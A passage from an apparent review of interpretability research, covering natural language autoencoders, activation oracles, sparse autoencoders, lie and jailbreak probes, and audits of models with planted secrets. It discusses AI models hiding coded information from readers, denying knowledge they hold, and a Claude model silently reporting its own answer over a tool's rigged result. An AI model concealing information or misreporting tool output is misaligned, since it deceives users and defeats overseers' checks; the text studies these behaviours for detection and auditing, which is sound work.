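*Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues, 2026) introduces the method. A natural language autoencoder (NLA) has two parts, both made from copies of the subject model. The *verbaliser* receives an activation in place of one word in its prompt and writes four or five short passages about it. The *reconstructor* takes only those passages as input and outputs an activation. Its copy of the model keeps only the layers up to the one under study, followed by a simple learned transformation.

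Untrained copies don't work, because the verbaliser has never received an activation in place of a word and produces nonsense. The researchers therefore begin with a *warm start*. They take snippets of text and record the activation at the end of each. Claude Opus 4.5 then writes a summary of what a language model would probably be considering at that point. The verbaliser learns to produce the summary from the activation, and the reconstructor learns to do the reverse.

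In the main stage, the verbaliser describes new activations and the reconstructor tries to rebuild the activations from those descriptions. The reconstructor learns by gradient descent to reduce its error. Gradients can't pass back through the choice of words, so the verbaliser is trained with reinforcement learning, which rewards it more for descriptions that lead to a smaller error. A penalty discourages it from moving too far from the writing style it learned in the warm start.

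The measure of success is the *fraction of variance explained* (FVE). If *h* is an activation, *ĥ* its reconstruction and *h̄* the average activation, then

FVE = 1 − (average of ‖*h* − *ĥ*‖²) / (average of ‖*h* − *h̄*‖²).

A reconstructor that ignored the text and always output the average activation would have an FVE of 0, and a perfect one would have an FVE of 1. Suppose there are only two activations, (1, 0) and (0, 1). Their average is (0.5, 0.5), and each has a squared distance of 0.5 from it. If the reconstructor outputs (0.8, 0.6) for the first and (0.6, 0.8) for the second, each squared error is 0.2² + 0.6² = 0.4, so the FVE is 1 − 0.4/0.5 = 0.2. If it outputs (0.96, 0.28) and (0.28, 0.96), each squared error is 0.08, so the FVE is 0.84.

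After the warm start, FVE was typically 0.3–0.4. By the end of training, it had risen to 0.6–0.8 for the Claude Haiku 3.5, Haiku 4.5 and Opus 4.6 NLAs. Their descriptions also became more informative, although some gains were small. In one test, another model answered questions about the input from the description alone, and its accuracy with the Opus 4.6 NLA rose only from 83% to 86%. A model that could read the input would probably do well on such tests too, so they show that the descriptions carry information but not that the NLA reveals anything hidden.

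NLAs take a lot of compute. Raising the FVE from 0.38 to 0.71 for Google's Gemma 3 27B took a day and a half on 16 high-end processors. Each description is about 500 tokens long, so describing every activation at one layer of a 10,000-token conversation would take about five million tokens. Researchers instead sample positions or concentrate on part of a conversation.

### From rabbit to mouse

The reconstructor can also turn an edited description into an edit of the subject model's activations. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues gave Opus 4.6 the first line of a couplet, "He saw a carrot and had to grab it". The model normally continued "His hunger was like a starving rabbit". At the line break, before the model had written any of the second line, the NLA's description mentioned a rabbit.

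To test whether the model was planning this rhyme, the researchers changed "rabbit" to "mouse" in the description, "habit" to "house" and "carrots" to "cheese". The reconstructor turned the original and edited descriptions into two activations. Subtracting the first from the second gave a direction Δ, which they added to the model's real activation *h* at the line break:

*h*′ = *h* + *α*‖*h*‖ × Δ/‖Δ‖,

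where *α* sets the strength. Using the difference avoids replacing *h* with an imperfect reconstruction and removes errors that the two reconstructions share.

With a strong enough edit, "rabbit" disappeared, and "mouse" and "house" became the most common endings. But the edit succeeded only about 50% of the time, and some of the new lines were odd, such as one ending "that of a mouse in a house of a cat". The plan might be spread across several positions, or matter more at a different layer. Replacing the whole activation with the edited reconstruction changed nothing in Opus 4.6, but in Haiku 3.5 it consistently produced "mouse" when the NLA read the layer where earlier work had located the plan.

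The word "mouse" was in the edited description, so the edit may simply have made the model more likely to write "mouse". A second experiment avoided this problem. A user asked Opus 4.6 for an odd number, but a formula in the system prompt (the developer's instructions) rewarded even ones. The model almost always gave an even number. The researchers then edited descriptions to say that even numbers were penalised. This edit never mentioned odd numbers, but it made the model give them more often than random edits did. The model's original tendency to give even numbers was fragile and did not reappear when the researchers used the public version.

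Šekrst and Geld (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining*, accept that such edits show a causal link between the activation and the choice, but question whether the NLA has found the model's belief about its reward. Adding Δ might work like adding a sentence to the prompt. The activation could instead represent the instructions or a tendency towards certain outputs, and the model would respond to the edit in the same way. Herrmann and Levinstein's condition of use faces the same difficulty.

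### Looking for hidden codes

ARC objected to rewarding a reporter for helping a second AI, because the reporter could hide coded information in its answers. NLA training uses a very similar reward, so the same objection applies. The reconstruction error can be low even if the text does not mean what it appears to mean.

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues looked for codes by changing the wording of descriptions while keeping their meaning. If the verbaliser encoded information in its choice or order of words, these changes should destroy that information and the FVE should fall sharply. Shuffling, paraphrasing and translating the passages into French caused only small drops, which did not grow during training. Cutting a description to two or three sentences, or removing its contradictions, caused much larger drops. But these edits also removed ordinary information, so the larger drops are not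 clear evidence of a code.

This result is reassuring about these NLAs, but later ones could still develop codes. In early runs without the warm start, some descriptions became garbled even as the FVE rose. The researchers think enough further training would probably produce a code.

Another way to get a good score would be to copy the input. The descriptions sometimes quote it, but they are limited to about 500 tokens, so they can't copy longer texts in full.

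### Confabulation

Even without a code, many details in the descriptions are false. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues had another model, Haiku 4.5, check claims about the input, which are the only claims a reader can verify directly. Claims about themes were right more often than claims about names or quotations. For a text about Korean historical records, the NLA got the subject right but named a source that the text didn't mention. Like this one, most false claims were related to the input.

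The researchers also compared descriptions at the last ten tokens of each text and found that claims appearing at several positions were more likely to be true than claims appearing at only one. They therefore look for recurring themes and check important findings by other methods. For example, when an NLA description suggested that Opus 4.6 had ignored a tool's wrong result in favour of an answer it had already computed, they used a separate method to trace the features responsible.

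They also tried using the reconstructor to detect false claims. If a claim has nothing to do with the activation, deleting it should make little difference to the reconstruction. On average, deleting true claims worsened the reconstruction more than deleting false ones, but the pattern was too noisy to judge a single claim. Deleting false claims related to the input also worsened it more than deleting unrelated ones. This makes sense, because the wrong Korean source still points the reconstructor towards Korean history. Training can therefore reward false details that are close to the truth.

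Lek, Xia and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Confabulation and Rethinking Reconstruction in Activation Explanations*, tested four NLAs that Anthropic had released for open models. Between 76% and 93% of the claims in the NLAs' descriptions were unsupported or contradicted by the input. When one input gave a performer's stage name and real name, the description correctly mentioned that there was a real name but gave three different versions of it, all invented. The descriptions were still informative enough for another model to pick the true continuation of a text from ten options at least 96% of the time.

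These percentages may overstate how much is wrong. If an NLA correctly reported something the subject model had inferred, the claim could still count as unsupported because the input didn't state it. Also, an automated judge decided which claims were unsupported. But the figures are high enough that a reader shouldn't accept any detail without checking it.

It is less clear whether training makes confabulation worse. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found that the rate of false claims about the input stayed roughly flat during training. Lek and colleagues trained new NLAs for three open models and found that unsupported claims increased as reconstruction improved. The two groups used different models and judges, which may explain the different results.

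### Rewarding more than the average

Lek and colleagues trace part of the problem to the reward, which may not increase when a description adds useful information. Suppose an activation points right, left, up or down with equal probability, and each direction is a vector of length 1. The description "horizontal" rules out two of the four. But if the reconstructor guesses "right", its squared error is 0 half of the time and 4 the other half, an average of 2. Any of the four guesses also has an average error of 2 without the description, so saying "horizontal" doesn't increase the verbaliser's reward.

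Their alternative, Flow-NLA, has the reconstructor use the description to remove noise from a copy of the activation. If the noisy copy lies between "right" and "up", knowing that the answer is horizontal is enough to identify it as "right". The verbaliser therefore gets a reward for narrowing down the possibilities, even when their average stays the same.

| Subject model | Unsupported or contradicted claims: standard NLA | Unsupported or contradicted claims: Flow-NLA | Questions about the input answered correctly: standard NLA | Questions about the input answered correctly: Flow-NLA |
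|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 83.7% | 71.9% | 79.7% | 80.3% |
| Gemma 3 12B | 77.8% | 60.8% | 84.2% | 83.8% |
| Apertus 1.5 8B | 81.3% | 72.8% | 77.5% | 78.4% |

The descriptions remain about as informative and contain fewer false claims, but most of their claims are still unsupported. The new reward also measures only how well the text helps recover the activation, not whether the text is true.

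Šekrst and Geld make a more basic objection. Successful reconstruction shows that a text *identifies* an activation, but not that it describes it correctly. A guest asked to fetch "the black coat by the door" may bring the right coat even if it is navy. The verbaliser and reconstructor train together, so they can learn phrases that identify the right activations even if the phrases are inaccurate. Lek and colleagues cite evidence for this from Zhang and Turner, who found that NLAs with different starting points reconstructed activations about equally well but differed in how plausible their descriptions were.

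This objection is a good reason not to take an FVE of 0.8 to mean that 80% of a description is true. It has less force when evidence from outside the NLA confirms a description. For example, some early versions of Opus 4.6 answered English messages in other languages. In one case, the NLA's descriptions mentioned Russian long before the model wrote any. This led the researchers to look for faulty training data, and they found examples in which someone had translated the prompt into English but left the answer in its original language.

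### Whether an oracle can tell when it is right

Oracles also invent details, and Karvonen and colleagues acknowledge that theirs often answer even when their confidence is low. One remedy is to ask the same question several times and keep only answers that agree. Bauer and colleagues tried this on models that had each learned to hint at a secret word without saying it. A single answer was right 46.6% of the time. Requiring at least eight of ten answers to agree kept 19.4% of the items, and 94.3% of those were right. Out of 1,000 items, this filter would reduce the wrong answers from 534 to about 11, but it would also reduce the right ones from 466 to about 183.

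*Confidence and Calibration of Activation Oracles* (Torrielli, Schneider-Kamp and Galke Poech, 2026) compared five ways to measure an oracle's confidence on the same kind of task, using four oracles and 6,000 samples for each method and oracle. AUROC here is the chance that a right answer gets a higher confidence score than a wrong one.

| Confidence score | AUROC across the four oracles |
|---|---|
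| A number from 0 to 100 that the oracle writes | 0.40–0.53 |
| The probability of "very high" among five labels | 0.64–0.81 |
| The probability of the answer it wrote | 0.67–0.91 |
| Agreement among twenty answers | 0.72–0.89 |
| The probability of its choice from a list of 20 words | 0.92–0.96 |

The confidence score an oracle writes is not a reliable guide to whether its answer is right. One oracle wrote "100" almost every time. Another gave 100% confidence to both a right answer and a wrong one in two examples where the secret word was "blue". Agreement among its samples was 75% for the right answer and 10% for the wrong one.

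A score that ranks answers well may still be too high or too low. If a score is *calibrated*, answers with 80% confidence are right 80% of the time. Among methods that let the oracle answer freely, agreement was the most reliably calibrated. Its calibration depends on how much randomness the sampling allows, but five secret words with known answers were enough to choose a good setting.

The oracles were also more accurate when choosing from a list, getting 53–65% of answers right compared with 22–43% when answering freely. Most wrong free answers were generic words such as "secret" or "password". In a third to a half of these cases, the oracle chose the right word once it had the list, so its free answer had left out information it had extracted. But an assessor looking for an unknown goal has no such list.

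### Blind spots

Bersia and Gaintseva (2026), in *When Activation Oracles Learn Not to Read*, found that training an oracle on the model under suspicion can make the oracle worse at finding what the assessor wants to know. They trained versions of Qwen3-8B to hint at one of five secret words, then trained a separate oracle on each version's activations. On the models trained only for this task, an oracle trained on the original Qwen3-8B recovered the word 94% of the time. Oracles trained on models with a different secret recovered it 71% of the time, and oracles trained on a model with the same secret only 35%.

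Which secret an oracle misses depends on the model it was trained on. When a model had two secrets, "leaf" and "moon", the oracle trained on a "leaf" model usually missed "leaf" but could still find "moon", and the reverse was true of the "moon" oracle. One possible explanation is that traces of the word were present throughout the oracle's training but rarely relevant to the answers, so the oracle learned to ignore them.

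A linear probe on the oracle's own activations could identify the word, so the oracle still contained the information. When Bersia and Gaintseva undid the oracle's training in its middle layers, the probability it gave to the right word increased. An oracle's failure to report something is therefore weak evidence that the subject model doesn't represent it. These results come from one base model and five words, and the differences were smaller for models that refused to give hints.

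It may be safer to train a decoder on the original model and reuse it on fine-tuned versions, as Karvonen and colleagues did. Blasi Núñez, Barmina and colleagues (2026) found in *Verbalizing Activation Differences with Natural Language Autoencoders* that NLAs can also work this way. After four subject models were lightly fine-tuned, reconstruction became noticeably worse only for the largest. They also had some success applying NLAs to the difference between a fine-tuned model's activations and the original's to find out what the fine-tuning had changed.

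Heavier training might change a model too much for an old decoder to work. Starting a decoder from the suspect model doesn't always create a blind spot. Anthropic built an NLA from a model with a planted goal, and the NLA's descriptions still mentioned that goal.

### Prompted and unprompted evidence

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues argue that an unprompted description is stronger evidence than an answer to a question. If an assessor asks an oracle whether the subject model thinks the user is Russian, the question suggests an answer. An NLA that mentions Russian when describing an English conversation received no such hint.

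An example with invented numbers shows how much this could matter. Suppose there is a 5% chance that the model represents the user as Russian. The oracle answers yes 90% of the time when the model does represent this, and 30% of the time when it doesn't. The NLA's descriptions mention Russian 20% of the time when the model represents it, and 0.5% of the time when it doesn't.

| Evidence | Chance that the model represents the user as Russian |
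|---|---|
| Before any reading | 5% |
| The oracle says yes | 14% |
| The NLA mentions Russian | 68% |
| The oracle says no | 0.7% |
| The NLA doesn't mention Russian | 4% |

The NLA's mention of something is much stronger evidence because false mentions are so rare. But the lack of a mention is very weak evidence of absence, since a short description leaves out most of what an activation contains. The oracle's "no" is more informative, provided the oracle can detect what it is asked about and doesn't answer "no" to everything. An assessor could therefore use an NLA to find possibilities and an oracle to check whether a particular one can be ruled out.

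The difference between the two kinds of decoder is smaller than this example suggests. An NLA's warm start trains it on Claude's guesses about what a language model is thinking about, so its descriptions may favour certain themes even without a question. Researchers can also give oracles neutral requests, such as describing what is happening in the text. The wording of a question also matters. When Fraser-Taliente and colleagues turned NLAs into oracles, simple rewordings changed the scores by about 10%.

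Reading many descriptions weakens the evidence from any one of them. With a false-mention rate of 0.5%, an assessor who read 1,000 descriptions would expect about five to mention Russian by mistake. If the assessor were looking for anything unusual, not just Russian, many more errors could seem striking. Repeated mentions are stronger evidence than a single one, but neighbouring activations share much of their content, so the NLA may make the same mistake several times in a row. A stronger check is to choose the theme from one set of conversations and then count how often it appears in another.

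## How reading knowledge differs from reverse-engineering a network

Probes and decoders can be used to read what an activation contains, but not to explain how the network produced it or uses it next. Researchers in *mechanistic interpretability* try to explain this by working out a trained network's internal procedures, much as an engineer might reconstruct source code from a compiled program.

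### Features, circuits and sparse autoencoders

A single neuron is hard to interpret because it often responds to several unrelated concepts, so researchers look for *features* instead. *Understanding AI from the Inside* defines a feature as a structure in the space of activations, often a direction, that signals a concept and influences behaviour related to it. Many researchers believe that networks represent more features than there are numbers in an activation by giving the features directions that overlap slightly.

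A *sparse autoencoder* (SAE) searches for features without being told which concepts to look for. Its encoder turns an activation *h* into a much longer list of feature strengths, most of them zero. Its decoder multiplies each strength by that feature's direction and adds up the results to get a reconstruction, *ĥ*. In the standard version, training minimises the average of

‖*h* − *ĥ*‖² + *λ* × (sum of the feature strengths),

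where *λ* sets the cost of using features. Suppose an activation is (3, 4) and the SAE has learned the directions (1, 0), (0, 1) and (0.6, 0.8). It can rebuild the activation with strengths of 3 and 4 on the first two directions, or with a strength of 5 on the last one alone. Both reconstructions are perfect, but the strengths add up to 7 in one case and 5 in the other, so training favours the single feature.

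Researchers then name each feature from the texts that activate it most. Chalmers describes Anthropic's 2024 study of Claude 3 Sonnet, in which the largest SAE had 34 million features, with about 100 active at a time. One feature responded to the Golden Gate Bridge, and amplifying it made Claude talk about the bridge obsessively. But just under half of the features seemed interpretable, and only a little over half of London's 32 boroughs had their own feature.

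A *circuit* is a set of components or features, and the connections between them, that together produce a behaviour. A well-known example uses two attention heads to continue a repeated pattern. Suppose "Anna Novak" appears in a text, followed later by another "Anna". One head has marked "Novak" as the word that came after the first "Anna", and the other finds this mark and copies "Novak" as the prediction. An *attribution graph* maps such connections for one particular output, using gradients to estimate how much each feature contributed.

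### Different questions

| | Reading knowledge | Reverse-engineering |
|---|---|---|
| Question | Does the model represent this claim as true? | How does the model produce this output? |
| Starting point | A claim or property chosen in advance | Features and connections discovered in the network |
| Test of success | Readings match known answers on new examples | Changing the identified parts changes the output as predicted |
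| What it can miss | Anything the assessor didn't ask about, and whether the model uses the information | Information that didn't affect this output, and any computation that the identified parts leave out |

Natural language autoencoders (NLAs) don't fit neatly into the first column, because they describe an activation without being given a claim to check.

The tests of success reflect two theories of what makes a state represent something. Probes rely on the first, on which a state represents cats if it carries information about them, for instance by being active when the input mentions them. On the second, a state represents cats if the system uses it as a representation of cats, so that amplifying it makes the system talk about cats or look for them. Chalmers thinks neither theory is complete alone.

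*Causal tracing* relies almost entirely on evidence of which internal states a model uses. In one study, researchers corrupted a language model's activations for the words "The Eiffel Tower", so that it no longer completed "The Eiffel Tower is in" with "Paris". They then restored the original activations piece by piece to see which ones brought the answer back. After they retrained a middle layer to produce "Rome", the model also advised people to fly to Rome to see the tower. But it didn't complete "Rome has a tower called" with the Eiffel Tower. The researchers had found part of the process that produces one answer, which is less than a belief that the model can use whether the prompt starts from the tower or from the city.

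The border between the two approaches depends partly on how "mechanistic interpretability" is defined. Chalmers notes that the term originally referred to work on circuits and now often covers any research on internal mechanisms. *Understanding AI from the Inside* uses a stricter definition that requires researchers to examine a model's internals and intervene on them to establish cause and effect. A plain probe meets only the first requirement. Under this definition, the Othello probes became mechanistic when researchers used the probes' directions to edit the model's internal representation of the board.

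### From concepts to a log of thoughts

Chalmers divides mechanistic interpretability by what researchers are trying to find. *Algorithmic* interpretability is the search for the procedure a system follows, as in research on circuits. *Representational* interpretability is the study of what the system's internal states stand for. It includes *conceptual* interpretability, which identifies concepts such as "Golden Gate Bridge", and *propositional* interpretability, which identifies complete claims and the system's attitude to them.

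SAEs are better suited to finding concepts than claims. Knowing which concepts are active isn't enough to tell which claim the system represents, as Chalmers's example of *kill* and *humans* shows. The system's attitude matters too, since a system that represents a war might believe that one has started or have the goal of starting one. Some features may not correspond to concepts at all. Claude 3 Sonnet's "sycophancy" feature is active when the model flatters someone, but a model can flatter without representing the idea of flattery.

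One way to get from concepts to claims is to detect which concepts belong together. If a model processes a text in which Greg lives in Italy and Maria lives in Japan, the same four concepts are active as would be if the two people swapped countries. Chalmers describes work by Feng and colleagues that uses one probe to find names and another to find countries. A third probe matches names to countries by comparing values that the model stores in a special part of each activation. The method can then recover the claim that Greg lives in Italy, but it works only for the types of claim its designers prepared it for.

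Chalmers's larger goal is *thought logging*, a running record of a system's most important beliefs, goals and other attitudes. A simple log for a chess program might record that it wants to win, that it gives itself an 80% chance of winning if it moves its queen to f8, and that it therefore aims to make that move. An ideal log would also give the reasons for each attitude and the mechanism that produced it, so it would require reverse-engineering the system as well as reading its attitudes.

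He finds that neither probes nor SAEs are enough for this. Probes can detect complete claims, but each claim needs its own probe and training examples with known answers. It is also unclear how to extend them from beliefs to goals. SAEs can reveal concepts nobody anticipated, so they suit an open-ended log better, but they seldom show how the concepts combine or what attitude the system takes. Their labels can also be too narrow, as when other bridges activate the Golden Gate feature.

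Chalmers wrote this in January 2025, before NLAs existed. An NLA's descriptions are closer to a thought log, since they can include whole claims and mention goals that nobody asked about. But they contain so many invented details that researchers would need to check a log built from them using other methods.

### The tool that returned 492

In one such check, Fraser-Taliente and colleagues applied both approaches to the same behaviour. Automated tests before the release of Claude Opus 4.6 showed that it sometimes ignored surprising results from its tools. In one test, Claude was told that tool outputs were hidden from the user for security reasons, but that it should report results accurately. The user then asked it to solve a simple arithmetic problem with a code tool. The right answer was 491, but the researchers had rigged the tool to return 492. Claude reported 491 and didn't mention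 the discrepancy.

The NLA's descriptions suggested that Claude had worked out 491 before calling the tool and then looked back at its own answer instead of the tool's. They also mentioned deception and something being incorrect, but only at the token where Claude gave the answer. The researchers therefore concluded that Claude noticed the discrepancy at that point and had not planned to deceive anyone.

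An attribution graph supported the account of how Claude produced the number. A feature for "ends with 91" was active across the original problem, before the tool ran, and a feature for "ends in 92" was active on the tool's result. Both affected the final answer, but Claude attended more strongly to the number it had computed itself.

Whether Claude deceived the user is a separate question. The answer 491 is correct as arithmetic and false only as a report of what the tool returned. On Cooney and colleagues' definition, it would therefore be a lie only if Claude meant it as such a report and believed the tool had returned something else. The graph shows that the tool's result reached the computation, but not what Claude meant by its answer. If the SAE had no feature for an intention to mislead, the graph couldn't show one. The NLA's mention of deception could reflect an intention to deceive,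 a recognition that the answer would look deceptive, or a confabulation. The lack of earlier mentions is only weak evidence against a plan to deceive, because the NLA's descriptions don't capture everything in an activation.

Further experiments could separate the question of mechanism from the question of motive. If researchers suppressed the "ends with 91" feature and Claude then reported 492, that would strengthen the account of the mechanism without revealing a motive. To investigate the motive, they could tell Claude that the user can see the tool's output. If Claude silently reported 491 only when the output was hidden, concealment would be a more plausible explanation. If it did so equally often in both cases, it was probably just trusting its own arithmetic.

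### Sparse autoencoders against plain probes

If SAEs find the concepts a model uses, a probe built on a few of their features should ignore irrelevant details and work better on unfamiliar data. Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues tested this in *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?* (2025) on 113 yes-or-no tasks, such as whether a headline had appeared on a front page. For each task, they selected the SAE features whose strengths differed most between the two answers and trained a logistic regression on them. They compared this probe with five ordinary methods that used the activations directly.

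With so many methods, one can look best by luck. The researchers therefore chose the best method for each task on one set of examples and scored it on another, both with and without SAE probes among the options. They chose SAE probes for 14 of the 113 tasks, but including these probes slightly lowered the average score. SAE probes also didn't meaningfully improve results when training examples were scarce, one answer was rare, or the researchers had flipped some of the labels. On eight tasks where the test data differed in kind from the training data, plain logistic regression did better than SAE probes.

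At Google DeepMind, Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues got similar results for harmful requests. They tested probes on new *jailbreaks*, which are prompts designed to make a model comply with requests it should refuse. The test also included harmless requests that look harmful, such as asking for synonyms of words in a dangerous prompt. A plain linear probe was nearly perfect. A single SAE feature couldn't fit the training data, and a probe with about 20 features did well on familiar kinds of prompt but clearly worse on new ones. Training the SAE further on conversations closed about half of the gap. A plain probe trained on the SAE's reconstructions also did worse than one trained on the original activations, which suggests the SAE had discarded relevant information.

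For probes that detect lies, the kind of training data matters more than whether they use SAE features or ordinary activations. In *Beyond Liars' Bench*, Moustafa, Feser and Mai (2026) trained logistic regressions on 1,000 examples of fabrication, omission and exaggeration, using both kinds of input from the same layer of Gemma 2 27B, and tested them on four other kinds of lie. For comparison, they trained and tested separate probes on each of those four kinds, using activations from after a follow-up question about whether the reply was deceptive.

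| Lie in the test (AUROC) | Other lies in training: activations | Other lies in training: SAE features | Same kind in training: activations | Same kind in training: SAE features |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| False claims about itself, such as being human | 0.67 | 0.67 | 0.92 | 0.92 |
| Denying that it knows the user's gender | 0.51 | 0.46 | 0.77 | 0.78 |
| Choosing an answer it believes is wrong, in a harmful context | 0.48 | 0.48 | 0.61 | 0.61 |
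| Denying that it knows hazardous facts | 0.35 | 0.31 | 0.79 | 0.76 |

Neither input transfers well to new kinds of lie, so the nearly equal scores in the first two columns are weak evidence by themselves. The last two columns show that SAE features keep most of the useful information but don't make it easier to read.

*Investigating task-specific prompts and sparse autoencoders for activation monitoring* (2025) describes earlier comparisons as mixed, with some finding a small benefit from sparse autoencoders (SAEs) when a probe uses each feature's highest value across all tokens. A probe on SAE features can also be easier to inspect. For example, the hallucination detector in *HalluSAE* (2026) gives most features a weight of zero, so a reader can see which ones contribute to a prediction.

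That helps only if the features are real. Researchers can't check this in a language model, because nobody has a list of its true features. *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* (Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues, 2026) therefore tested SAEs on artificial data made from known features. Three of four leading SAE designs recovered only 7–9% of those features, even though their reconstructions explained about 71% of the variance. As with NLAs, good reconstruction doesn't guarantee a correct description.

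### The turn to practical tests

These results led Smith and colleagues to put less work into SAEs, though they still expected SAEs to be useful for investigating unexplained behaviour, including in audits. In *Takeaways from our recent work on SAE probing*, Kantamneni's team recalls that SAEs repeatedly looked promising until it found a stronger method to compare them with.

In December 2025, *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* described a broader change in the DeepMind team's approach. The team would choose problems that matter for safety and measure progress on test tasks, instead of trying to reverse-engineer whole networks. It would try simple methods first, including prompting and probing, and develop complicated ones only if those failed. *Shallow Review of Technical AI Safety, 2025* estimated that the equivalent of 30 to 60 full-time researchers were working in this style.

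This approach, called *pragmatic interpretability*, brings the field closer to knowledge reading, since both judge a method by whether it answers a chosen question correctly. *The pragmatic interpretability trap* argues that pursuing a score will crowd out understanding. It cites the NLA as an example, because nobody can trace which part of an activation led to a particular statement. The objection has some force for knowledge reading, where a high score on known cases may not carry over to the unknown cases that matter. But the SAE comparisons show why tests are needed, because features with plausible names were worse than a plain probe at detecting harmful requests.

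### A combined method and its missing control

Park, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *MechELK*, use tools from reverse-engineering to elicit latent knowledge. Their method has three stages:

1. *Locate.* Compare the SAE features that are active when a question is followed by the right answer with those active for wrong answers. Then find the layer where copying in the activation from the right-answer text most increases the model's probability of giving that answer.
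2. *Verify.* Push the model's activation slightly along each of these features, and keep those that raise the probability of the right answer by enough.
3. *Elicit.* Add a weighted sum of the remaining features to the activation and let the model answer again.

Park and colleagues tested MechELK on questions about common misconceptions, on quirky models trained to give wrong answers, and on 400 scenarios involving possible deception. They compared it with a linear probe, contrast-consistent search (CCS), a general "honesty" direction, a probe on SAE features, and activation patching (replacing a whole activation). MechELK did best in every setting. For example, with Llama 3 8B on the misconception questions, it got 82.3% right, compared with 74.2% for CCS and 68.4% for the linear probe.

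Every stage of MechELK uses the right answer to the question being tested. It looks for features that make the model more likely to give that answer, amplifies them, and counts a success if the model then gives it. The linear probe and CCS are not given the right answers to test questions, so the comparison is unfair.

The method might therefore elicit wrong answers just as well. Suppose a model gives four options probabilities of 50%, 30%, 15% and 5%, and the second is correct. MechELK searches for features that favour the second option and might raise its probability to 60%. Given the third option as its target instead, it would search for features that favour that one, and with 65,536 features at each layer it might well find some. A simple control would be to run the method with wrong answers as targets, but Park and colleagues don't report one. If the method elicited wrong answers almost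 as often as right ones, its successes would show only that the researchers could steer the model.

Removing the verification stage lowered accuracy from 82.3% to 76.1%, but this doesn't address the problem, because the other stages still used the answer. The paper also argues that if a small push raises the probability of the right answer, some larger push must make it the most likely one. This doesn't follow, since another option may rise faster or the effect may fade. The paper also misreports average accuracy, giving 84.7% for MechELK and 78.5% for CCS when the figures in its main results average about 83.4% and 74.0%.

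Combining the approaches could still work. A fairer test would run the search for every option without knowing which was right, choose the option with the strongest score, and compare the accuracy of these choices with a probe's. Until someone does this, MechELK's results are not good evidence that reverse-engineering improves knowledge elicitation.

### Explaining why a reading is wrong

Reverse-engineering may be more useful for explaining a reading than for producing one. A probe's accuracy doesn't show what the probe responds to, so an assessor can't easily predict where it will fail. Discovering that Othello-GPT records squares as "mine" or "yours" explained why the early linear probes had failed and led to a much better one.

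SAE features have helped researchers find misleading cues in training data. Smith and colleagues took their harmful and harmless prompts from different collections, and the SAE probes revealed differences in formatting, such as prompts that ended in brackets. They removed these differences before their main comparison, which may also have kept the plain probes from relying on them. Kantamneni and colleagues trained an SAE probe to detect the phrase "living room" in English sentences, then tested it on altered text. One of its eight features responded to mentions of living rooms, but another responded to equipment for scientific experiments. Keeping only the most relevant feature raised the probe's AUROC by 0.024. However, they found that simpler methods could identify many of the same problems in data.

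Explanations could be most useful where no labels exist. Scores on cases that people can check can't distinguish ARC's direct translator from its human simulator, but tracing what a reporter's answer depends on might. If researchers edited the predictor's record of the diamond's location without changing the predicted video, and the reporter's answer changed, the reporter would be doing more than describing what a viewer would believe.

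*Understanding AI from the Inside* similarly argues that when a monitoring probe signals deception, researchers need to intervene on the model to check whether the alarm is false, and need a fuller analysis to learn why the model is deceiving. The paper acknowledges that such analyses require substantial resources and are often incomplete. Most methods for finding circuits explain how a model produced a single token, while an agent's deception may develop over thousands. Even a correct account of one mechanism may leave out others that produce the same behaviour.

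## Tests on models that hold a planted secret

Researchers test whether internal readings help an auditor by using model organisms, which are models with a planted secret, so the researchers already know the correct answer. They give auditors different tools and count how often auditors find the secret with each one.

These experiments compare questioning methods, which need only black-box access, with internal methods, which need the model's activations. Questioning can fail in principle, for example against a cryptographic switch. The experiments measure how often it fails in practice, on models that use their secrets but deny or withhold them when asked.

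### A secret word

The simplest of these models play a guessing game like Taboo. In *Towards eliciting latent knowledge from LLMs with mechanistic interpretability*, Cywiński, Ryd and colleagues (2025) trained 20 versions of Gemma 2 9B, each with its own secret word, such as "smile". Each model gives hints about its word but never says it, and doesn't confirm a correct guess. The word is missing from the training conversations, so the model has to infer it from the hints it learns to give.

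One internal method was the *logit lens*, which takes the activations at an earlier layer and applies the model's last step to them, scoring every possible next token. The researchers used it at layer 32, averaged the resulting probabilities over the model's reply, and ignored any word the reply contained. The other internal method found the sparse autoencoder (SAE) features most active during the reply and matched them to words.

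| Method | Secret word found in at least one of ten attempts | Share of all attempts that succeeded |
|---|---|---|
| Asking directly | 0% | 0% |
| Adversarial prompts | 17.5% | 2.4% |
| Text completion, weaker version | 15% | 2% |
| Text completion, stronger version | 70% | 57.5% |
| A second model guesses from the hints | 95% | 54.5% |
| Logit lens, one guess | 35% | 16.5% |
| SAE, one guess | 35% | 12% |
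| Logit lens, five guesses | 75% | 35% |
| SAE, five guesses | 55% | 35% |

In text completion, the model continues a partly written text instead of answering a question. The logit lens with five guesses has a better result in the first column, but the comparison is uneven because it allowed up to 50 words over ten attempts, while text completion allowed only ten.

The most successful method was to read the hints. Cywiński and colleagues give this result little weight, because a model hiding an objective would not give clues to it. But the result does mean that the game is a better test of whether a secret can be read from the activations than of whether an auditor needs the activations to find it.

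### Three secrets, two kinds of question

In a follow-up, *Eliciting Secret Knowledge from Language Models*, Cywiński and colleagues compared three kinds of secret. The first was again a word. The second was an instruction written in the prompt in Base64, a standard code for writing data as plain characters. The model obeys the instruction, for instance by replying in the style of a telegram, but refuses to decode it. The third was the user's gender, in the model that gives advice to suit it but denies knowing it.

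The auditor was a small language model that was told what kind of secret to look for. It made one guess when the secret was a word or a gender, and five when it was an instruction. For ordinary questions, such as a request for a hint or for advice about posture, the auditor was given the exchange and sometimes the output of a method that uses the model's internal states. For direct questions, which tried to make the model holding the secret reveal it, the researchers also tested questioning methods.

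| Secret | Type of question | Exchange only | With the best internal method | With the best questioning method |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Word | Ordinary | 42.1% | 85.1% | Not tested |
| Instruction | Ordinary | 23.7 | 48.8 | Not tested |
| Gender | Ordinary | 51.8% | 85.4% | Not tested |
| Word | Direct | 1.1% | 4.1% | 7.2% |
| Instruction | Direct | 13.4 | 52.2 | 96.8 |
| Gender | Direct | 50.5% | 87.0% | 97.7% |

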